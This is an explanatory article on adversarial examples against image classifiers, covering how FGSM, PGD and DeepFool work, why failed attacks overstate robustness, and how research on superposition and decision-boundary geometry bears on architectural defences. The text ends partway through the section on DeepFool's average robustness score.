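# Adversarial attacks as a test of defences that change a neural network's geometry

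## What does it mean to judge a defence by attacking it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could make image classifiers fail on pictures that looked unchanged to a person. Researchers have since proposed many defences. The best known is adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples. Other defences change the network's architecture, such as its activation function or the way it combines outputs. The designers of these defences want to alter the network's geometry, which can mean the position and shape of the boundaries between its classes, or the way it arranges features internally.

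The usual test of such a defence is to attack the altered network and see whether the attack now fails or needs a larger change to the input. This test has a poor record. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a history of researchers publishing defences that they had tested only against weak attacks and that stronger attacks then broke.

### Classifiers, boundaries and a panda

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel intensities and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The network's answer is the class with the largest logit. A softmax usually then turns the logits into probabilities, but it keeps their order and so never changes the answer.

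A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of test images, has 784 pixels, so each image is a point in 784-dimensional space. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest-scoring labels tie. An attacker has to push the input across this boundary to change its label.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the example that most introductions still use. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a faint pattern that changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person would still see the same panda.

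The direction of a change to an input matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits, with a standard deviation of 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero. Random noise is therefore a poor test of how near the decision boundary is, and an attacker has to search for the right direction.

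### Measuring the distance

Write r for the perturbation, the difference between the changed input and the original. Two ways of measuring its length dominate the literature:

- The ℓ2 norm, ‖r‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖r‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel.

A robustness figure can only be interpreted if its norm is known, because the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ length of 0.1 and an ℓ2 length of 2.8, while changing one pixel by 1 gives a length of 1 in both norms.

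Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that neither norm is a good model of a real attacker. They defend the norms because claims stated in them are precise enough to refute, and because a network that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the robustness of a classifier at a point x as the length of the smallest perturbation that changes its label:

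Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ such that label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

Geometrically, this is the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact distance. For a deep network, Szegedy and colleagues called the exact computation a hard problem and approximated it instead, as has most later work. Attacks are the usual way to approximate it.

The results come in two forms. In a fixed-budget test, the evaluator chooses a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, and measures robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. In a minimum-norm test, the attack has no budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the evaluator reports the mean or median size of these perturbations. DeepFool, the attack named in the 2015 paper's title, is of this kind. Success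 rates are useless in a test without a budget because any attack should eventually succeed, even if it has to turn the image into a picture of something else.

The evaluator can also use one set of minimum distances to estimate robust accuracy at every budget ε, by counting the inputs whose distance is greater than ε. Sensible budgets have an upper limit. Carlini and colleagues point out that when pixels range from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

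### Two standard attacks

Most attacks use the loss, L(x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the true label y a low score. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of the image x to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step:

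x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change. Multiplying by ε then moves every pixel by the full ℓ∞ budget in the direction that increases the loss.

On a two-class linear model, the FGSM perturbation is provably the worst one within the budget. If the input has n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error to 99%.

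Deep networks are not linear, and a direction that is right at x may be wrong a short way off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. Each round moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss at the current point. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the version for an ℓ2 budget, in which the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection is onto a ball.

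Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This was reasonable for the networks they examined, but it may not hold for networks of a different design.

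### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker can see the network's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. If the system returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how they change between queries. If it returns only a label, some attacks start from an input that the network already misclassifies and move along the decision boundary towards the original input. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

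In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples for it with a white-box attack, and tries them on the target. The attack doesn't use the target's gradients. It often works, because networks with different structures or different training data tend to share weaknesses.

A test of a defence should normally assume a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. A white-box attacker can also do everything a black-box attacker can, so robustness to all white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. Carlini and colleagues also ask for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs with full knowledge of the particular defence.

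### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, because it produces an image that anyone can check by measuring its distance from the original and running the network to confirm the wrong label. If the attack fails, the evaluator knows only that one search, with its particular settings, found nothing. There may be no adversarial example within the allowed distance, or the search may have missed it.

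Apart from measurement errors, an attack can overestimate a network's robustness but cannot underestimate it. The shortest perturbation an attack finds is at least as long as the shortest one that exists, so its length is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Robust accuracy measured under an attack is likewise an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof, such as one certifying a radius within which no perturbation can change the label.

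A toy case shows the size of error that can result. Take a classifier with two inputs and two classes that decides by the sign of

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2

The boundary is the straight line where f is zero. At the point (1, 1), f equals 5, and the distance to the line is 5 divided by √(3² + 4²), which is 1. The shortest path to the line is perpendicular to it and meets it at (0.4, 0.2).

Now suppose a crude attack can change only x₁. It must move x₁ to −0.67 to reach the line, a distance of 1.67. Just past that point it finds an adversarial example, so 1.67 is a correct upper bound on the distance to the nearest one, but it is two thirds too high. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.3, the attack fails and the evaluator records the input as robust, although an adversarial example lies barely more than 1 away.

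The same thing happens across a test set. Suppose ten correctly classified inputs lie at true distances of 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0. At a budget of 1.3, six of them have adversarial examples within reach, so the true robust accuracy is 40%. The crude attack finds only three of the six, which gives a robust accuracy of 70%. It also overestimates the mean distance as 1.83, when the true mean is 1.1.

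Real networks show the same pattern. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained network in several ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Croce and Hein later combined four attacks into a fixed set called AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) lists the same network's accuracy under AutoAttack.

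| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% |

An evaluator who had run only the first transfer attack would have thought the network almost immune. The original paper's main figure, 45.8%, was more reliable, and AutoAttack lowered it by less than two points. But when Croce and Hein attacked over 50 published models, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all cases but one, with a drop of more than 10% for 13 of them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats the warning that researchers often quantify robustness improperly,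 and uses AutoAttack for that reason.

Estimates of the minimum distance vary at least as much between attacks. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report an average perturbation of 0.0019 of the image's ℓ2 norm with DeepFool and 0.047 with FGSM, about 25 times as much. Part of that gap arises because they gave FGSM a single ε for the whole data set, the smallest at which the network misclassified 90% of the images, rather than the smallest that worked for each image. Even so, someone with only the FGSM figure would have greatly overestimated the distance to the decision boundaries.

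A defence that changes a network's geometry is especially hard to judge by attacking it. PGD, DeepFool and similar attacks use the network's own gradients to choose a perturbation, and a change that moves the decision boundaries usually changes those gradients too. If the attack then needs a larger perturbation, the boundary may be farther from the input, or the attack may have become worse at finding it.

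Croce and Hein changed how well an attack worked without moving the network's decision boundaries. They took a published CIFAR-10 model and divided all its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Dividing by a positive constant never changes which logit is largest, so all four versions make the same decision on every input and have the same boundaries. With the original logits, the network's confidence was so close to 100% that the computer rounded almost every entry of the gradient to zero (an instance of gradient masking), and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. When they scaled the logits down, the same attack gave a much lower robust accuracy.

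## Why might changing a network's geometry make it harder to fool?

Architectural defences are usually based on an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. If some property of a network's structure makes it easy to fool, removing that property should help. Two of these explanations directly concern geometry. One is that networks are too linear, and the other is that they pack too many features into too few dimensions. Other researchers have measured decision boundaries without endorsing either explanation.

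### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are easy to fool because they are too linear. Researchers had earlier attributed the problem to the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Their argument rests on the sum behind FGSM. In a linear model, the attack moves each pixel by ε in the direction that suits the sign of its weight, so every pixel adds to the shift in the score:

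shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

Here n is the number of pixel values and m the average size of a weight. If m is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, the score shifts by about 0.4 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, and by about 75 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the terms would cancel and the photograph's score would typically shift by about εm√n, or 0.2. Random noise therefore does much less harm than a deliberate perturbation of the same size.

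The shift can cause a misclassification only if it is larger than the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score. The ordinary score is also a sum over all the pixels and may grow with n too, so the growth of the shift doesn't by itself show that the network can be fooled.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence that the whole network is also nearly linear. FGSM treats the network as if it were linear, yet with ε = 0.25 it made a maxout network, which also consists of piecewise-linear units, misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits. When they moved an image along the FGSM direction, the logits changed almost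 linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range.

If linearity makes networks easy to fool, a less linear network should resist attacks better. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a shallow network of radial basis function (RBF) units, which respond strongly only to inputs near a stored centre and more weakly in every direction away from it. The network still misclassified 55.4% of the digits under the same attack, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on unaltered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks "naturally immune" in the sense that their confidence is low when they are fooled. Robust accuracy, the usual measure, ignores confidence, and by that measure a network that fails on more than half its inputs after a single gradient step is not robust. Among deeper versions, every model with enough of this nonlinearity to resist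 the attack had a high error on its own training data. The researchers concluded that making a network easy to train is in tension with making it hard to fool.

Later measurements are evidence against the idea that less linear networks are more robust. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a method for finding exactly where a ReLU network passes from one linear piece to another along a given line. An image and its FGSM adversarial example lay on different pieces, whereas they would lie on the same piece if the linear account were literally true. The FGSM direction also crossed more pieces than a random direction. Networks trained to be robust tended to behave more linearly than ordinary ones.

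*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports a similar result with a different measure. For pairs of points near an image, it measures how far the loss between them departs from a straight line. Averaged over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the departure was about two orders of magnitude smaller in two robustly trained networks than in an ordinary one.

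These results don't contradict the arithmetic, because the shift εmn depends on the size of the weights as well as on linearity. A network that is almost linear around an input is easy to fool only if its slope there is steep. But the results do undermine the advice to designers to add nonlinearity. Adding it gives no particular reason to expect robustness unless it also makes the score less sensitive to the input or moves the boundary farther from the input.

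### Features that share directions

The other explanation concerns the network's internal space. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often model a layer's activations as a sum of features. Each feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel, and has its own direction in the layer's space. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles, but it can store more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works as long as only a few features are active at once.

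The cost is interference. If feature i is active with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, of length 1, then reading off feature j gives

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

The sum on the right is the interference. Suppose that feature j overlaps with 50 others, each by +0.1 or −0.1. An ordinary input activates two or three of them, so the interference is small. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 can choose the sign of each change so that the effects add up, and the interference then shifts the reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Changing feature j itself by 0.1 would shift the reading by only 0.1. This is the same linear sum as before, with the overlaps between features in place of the weights. It suggests that a network with less crowded features should be harder to fool.

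Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a very small network's vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and that this vulnerability closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended these experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct all 100. It has no classes or decision boundary, so "vulnerability" here means how much the reconstruction worsens under a perturbation whose ℓ2 length is 10% of the average input's. To control superposition, they trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, since a network packs in more features when each feature is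 zero more often. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs.

Gorton and Lewis also tested how adversarial training affects superposition. It reduced the number of features per dimension, and in the networks they compared, average interference was about twice as high without it. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps between features matters as well as the amount.

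Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real network is less direct. Nobody can list the true features of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. It rebuilt activations more accurately for adversarially trained versions, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many of these features as clean images did, while FGSM examples activated hardly any more. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in ResNet-18 and see whether robustness changed as a result.

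Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task with real classes. Each input contains numerical evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network must compress this evidence into a layer of m units. Because the correct label can be recalculated after any perturbation, it is always clear whether an attack has fooled the network or changed the correct answer.

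For this network they derived the most effective perturbation for turning class j into class k:

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Here Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and wⱼ is the direction the network uses to read out class j. Every input belonging to a third class i changes in proportion to wᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ), so the attack alters evidence for unrelated classes whenever their directions overlap with those of j or k. PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored 0. This agreement is largely expected, because the network is linear and its gradients, which PGD follows, already point along combinations of these directions.

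In the control experiment, the layer had as many units as there were classes. The network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When the number of units was fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes rose. The geometry also accounted for how often attacks transferred between models. Only 5% transferred when the training data left networks free to arrange their features differently, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on all of them.

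Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they measured how strongly the overlaps between class directions correlated with each successful attack's effect on the classes other than its source and target. The correlation was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. In networks without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also compressed the features and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

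Stevinson and colleagues calculated the low correlation at ten units from successful attacks, so the wider networks still had adversarial examples, but overlap between the class directions explained little of the structure of those examples. Interference elsewhere in the network may have caused them, or something else may have. The paper concludes that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, so removing it might still leave a network that is easy to fool.

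In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition in the toy networks because the network stops storing the features that an attacker can most easily corrupt, which leaves fewer to store. He used Gorton and Lewis's design but multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6, to make them strong, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2, to make them weak. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tried. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

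The result is clean partly because he chose the range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently removed extra features. His attack budget, 10% of the average input's length, is also roughly 1, while no weak feature can exceed 0.2. An attack could therefore be several times larger than any weak feature, so a network trained against it gains little by keeping those features. Whether real networks discard features in the same way is still unknown.

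There is also evidence that they sometimes do the reverse. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively uses. They calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and took the exponential of the entropy of these shares, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), which equals 100 if 100 features have equal shares. They then used PGD to adversarially train networks of several kinds and sizes.

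The number of effective features did not fall every time, as it should have if robustness always required less superposition. It fell by up to 60% on ten-class problems, but on two-class problems it rose to as much as twice its starting value. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them. In ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold. Gorton and Lewis had concluded that robustness reduces superposition in the same architecture, but they used a different data set and a different indirect measure. Both measures depend on the quality of the autoencoder, and Bereska and colleagues recommend theirs only for comparisons. It is hard to say which measure is nearer the truth, but it seems unlikely that robustness always comes with fewer features.

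Much of this evidence shows that training a network to be robust changes its internal geometry. An architectural defence depends on the reverse, that changing the geometry makes the network robust. The experiments that show this directly used toy networks.

### Measuring the boundary directly

Another approach is to study where the decision boundaries lie and how they bend. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so the boundary near an image is a surface with 3,071 dimensions. Each point on the surface has 3,071 mutually perpendicular directions along it, each with a principal curvature that measures how sharply the surface bends in that direction. A curvature of zero means the surface is flat in that direction.

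In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) measured the curvature of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small networks. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and clearly curved in a few. Many of the curved directions were the same across images. The networks were vulnerable to perturbations along these directions but insensitive to perturbations along the rest, which gives designers a reason to try to flatten the boundary.

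Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, surveyed the boundaries in more detail. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the smallest perturbation, in ℓ2 length, that changed the label. They then searched for the smallest one at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50, each at right angles to all the others. To examine the boundary between these directions, they drew 100 random mixtures of them and found the boundary along each by repeatedly halving the interval that contained it.

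The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one when each image is moved a set distance along its first or tenth adversarial direction.

| ℓ2 length of perturbation | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
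| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

For every image, a perturbation of length 0.5 in any of ten perpendicular directions fooled the ordinary network. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly up to the fiftieth direction, and in most cases it did not jump from one direction to the next. Adversarial examples are therefore not isolated pockets or sharp spikes in the boundary, which supports the prediction by Goodfellow and colleagues that they fill broad regions. This also makes defences harder to design, because pushing the boundary back in one or several directions leaves it almost as close in many others.

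Paiton and colleagues measured curvature on 50 of the images, in ten directions for each. They trained these networks with a smooth activation function because curvature depends on second derivatives, which aren't useful in a ReLU network. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter as well as more distant, and the difference was largest in the directions where the boundary was closest. They report a positive correlation between curvature and vulnerability, consistent with the earlier work.

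Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. This is the most relevant finding for architectural defences, but it rests on a narrow comparison. They tested only two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, and both are residual networks with the same basic design. They used four CIFAR-10 models, one ordinary and one adversarially trained for each architecture, and each came from a single training run. For the WideResNet, they measured curvature on only ten images. The adversarially trained WideResNet had more distant boundaries than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but their training settings also differed, so either the architecture or the settings could explain the gap. The comparison shows that swapping one conventional residual network for another changes the boundary little.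 Neither network was designed to change the boundary, and a defence that alters the activation function or the way outputs combine might do more.

The distances are also upper bounds, like those from any attack, and they exclude places where the boundary lies outside the range of valid pixel values. At least 40% of the random mixtures met the boundary within that range for the ordinary network, and at least 60% did for the adversarially trained one.

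Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the regions between the boundaries instead. They collected images that a network assigned to one class with more than 90% confidence and estimated how many dimensions the collection filled. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while photographs of a single class fill about 10 by the same measure. They argue that a region that fills nearly every dimension must pass close to any image. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust network.

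This is a correlation, and the method may produce some of it. Salvatore and colleagues made each image by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%. If a network is easy to fool, a small change is enough, so the finished images stay close to the noise and keep its very high dimension. The estimated dimension may therefore partly reflect how easily the network is fooled, which it is supposed to explain.

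### Moving the boundary or spoiling the route to it

All these accounts suggest ways to move the decision boundary farther from the inputs. But an architectural change can also leave the boundary where it was while spoiling the gradients that an attack follows to reach it. The two-input classifier from the previous section shows the difference. It classifies inputs by the sign of f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, and its boundary is a distance of 1 from the point (1, 1).

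Changing the constant from −2 to +3 moves the boundary to a distance of 2, and the point really is harder to attack. (The boundary also moves closer to inputs on the other side, so a useful defence has to reshape it and not merely shift it.)

Suppose instead that the designer keeps f and passes it through a function that flattens out at both ends:

g(x) = tanh(10 f(x))

This new score, g, is zero exactly where f is zero, so every input keeps its label and the boundary is still 1 away from (1, 1). But g is so flat at (1, 1) that its gradient there is smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰. A computer will normally round that to zero, as happened with the large logits in Croce and Hein's test, and an attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in.

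The risk of such defects, commonly called gradient obfuscation, is greatest for defences that follow the linearity account, because a common way to make a network less linear is to use units that flatten out or jump. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) found that training a network to be more linear around its inputs made it less prone to gradient obfuscation. Even the superposition experiments needed precautions. Elhage and colleagues calculated their attacks from the toy network's weights to avoid gradient masking by its ReLU units, and Gorton and Lewis added a little noise to each input before taking the gradient. The k-winners-take-all activation function, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, was designed to spoil the gradients.

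## How does DeepFool measure the distance to a decision boundary?

DeepFool estimates the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary by applying the exact distance formula for a linear classifier to a deep network. It approximates the network as linear around the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats the calculation from there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed it because FGSM was fast but inaccurate, while Szegedy and colleagues' optimisation method was accurate but too slow for large images.

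### From a flat boundary to a curved one

A linear two-class classifier decides by the sign of

f(x) = w · x + b

where w holds one weight for each pixel. The attacker wants the shortest perturbation r that brings the score to zero, which means that w · r must equal −f(x). The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so r must be at least |f(x)|/‖w‖ long. It can be that short only if it points along w, at right angles to the boundary. This gives

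r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

which is the projection of x onto the boundary. For the earlier two-input classifier, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, w is (3, 4) and the score at (1, 1) is 5, so the formula gives r = (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1.

A deep network's score is not linear, but close to the current point xᵢ its tangent is a fair approximation:

f(xᵢ + r) ≈ f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ) · r

The right-hand side is a linear classifier with the gradient in place of the weights. DeepFool projects the point onto the boundary of that classifier:

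rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ

It then recomputes the score and the gradient at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. The final perturbation is the sum of the steps, so its length is the straight-line distance from the original image to the last point, even if the steps change direction. When the input is a single number, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The procedure also resembles PGD, except that the formula sets the size of each step, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose it.

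A circular boundary is simple enough to work through by hand. Let

f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1

so that the boundary is the circle of radius 1 around the origin, and start from (2, 0). The true distance to the boundary is 1. The gradient is (2x₁, 2x₂), and every step runs along the horizontal axis.

| Current point | Score f | Length of gradient | Length of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
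| (1.25, 0) | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 |
| (1.025, 0) | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.0247 |
| (1.0003, 0) | 0.0006 | 2.0006 | 0.0003 |

Three steps bring the point to within 0.0003 of the boundary, but it never crosses. Each step replaces x₁ with the average of x₁ and 1/x₁, and the average of a positive number and its reciprocal is never below 1. In exact arithmetic, the algorithm would never stop, because it repeats until the label changes.

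Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that DeepFool often stops on the boundary like this, so they multiply the total perturbation by 1.02. On the circle, this overshoot moves the final point to about (0.98, 0), just inside, and the recorded distance is about 1.02, which is about 2% too long. The same factor applies to every network, so it has little effect on comparisons.

DeepFool's stopping rule varies. *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019), a doctoral thesis by DeepFool's first author, counts a point exactly on the boundary as having changed its label. The attack library CleverHans stops after 50 steps by default. It also adds 0.00001 to the size of the score at each step, which on the circle would be just enough for the fourth step to cross the boundary.

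The circle is an easy case because every gradient points straight away from the centre, so all the steps lie on the shortest path. If the boundary has another shape, the steps may leave that path, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may miss the smallest perturbation.

### Logits or probabilities

Multiplying f by a positive constant does not change DeepFool's steps, because the score and the gradient scale by the same factor, which cancels in the formula. Dividing a network's logits by 10 or 100, as Croce and Hein did, would therefore not affect DeepFool, apart from rounding.

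Converting the logits to probabilities changes the distance that DeepFool measures. If f is the gap between the logits of two classes, the gap between their softmax probabilities is tanh(f/2), which is zero on the same boundary. But if DeepFool uses the probabilities, its step has length |sinh(f)|/‖∇f‖ instead of |f|/‖∇f‖. At the point (1, 1) in the linear example, where f is 5, the first step would be 14.8 long instead of 1. It would cross the boundary, so the algorithm would stop and the evaluator would record a distance about fifteen times too large.

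The CleverHans implementation of DeepFool uses logits. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) states the same formulas for class probabilities, so it helps to check which version each evaluation used before comparing their distances.

### More than two classes

A network with many classes has a boundary with each rival of the current label, and DeepFool has to find the nearest. Let c be the class that the network gives the original image. For every other class k, the algorithm computes

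f′ₖ = fₖ(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ)

w′ₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f_c(xᵢ)

The first quantity is the amount by which the logit of class k trails that of class c. The second is the direction in which class k catches up fastest. If the network were linear, the points labelled c would fill a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, and each face would be a boundary with one rival. The distance to the boundary with class k would be

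|f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖

DeepFool picks the class l for which this is smallest and moves to that face:

rᵢ = |f′ₗ| w′ₗ / ‖w′ₗ‖²

The minus sign disappears because f′ₗ is negative until the label changes. At the next point, the algorithm computes a new polyhedron and may choose a different rival class.

The nearest boundary is not always the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose a network gives an image logits of 10 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 5 for "ship", and w′ has length 1 for "dog" and 5 for "ship". The estimated distance is 2/1 = 2 to the boundary with "dog" and 5/5 = 1 to the boundary with "ship". DeepFool therefore moves the image towards the boundary with "ship", even though "dog" has a higher logit.

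This comparison requires a gradient for every class at every step, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. To save time, CleverHans by default compares only the ten classes with the highest logits, including the current one. It can therefore miss a nearer boundary with a low-scoring class, and so may overestimate the distance.

### Other norms and restricted directions

The same reasoning works for the ℓ∞ norm. The shortest perturbation now changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction helps:

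rᵢ = |f′ₗ| sign(w′ₗ) / ‖w′ₗ‖₁

Here ‖w′ₗ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w′ₗ, and DeepFool also uses this norm to choose the nearest class. In the linear example, both input values fall by 5/(3 + 4), or about 0.71. On a two-class linear model, this perturbation is the same as FGSM's, except that ε is calculated for each input instead of fixed in advance.

DeepFool can also measure the distance to the boundary along a limited set of directions. To do this, Moosavi Dezfooli projects w′ onto those directions before computing the step. If only x₁ may change in the linear example, w changes from (3, 4) to (3, 0) and the distance rises from 1 to 5/3, or about 1.67, which matches the result of the crude attack on this classifier.

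Moosavi Dezfooli used this version to attack a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, restricting the perturbations to one band of spatial frequencies at a time. The network was easiest to fool with low-frequency patterns, which change brightness gradually across the image, and became more robust as the frequency rose. This is evidence against defences that treat adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise and try to filter them out.

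### The average robustness score and the 2015 results

To compare whole networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the relative length of the perturbation over the test images:

ρ = mean of ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

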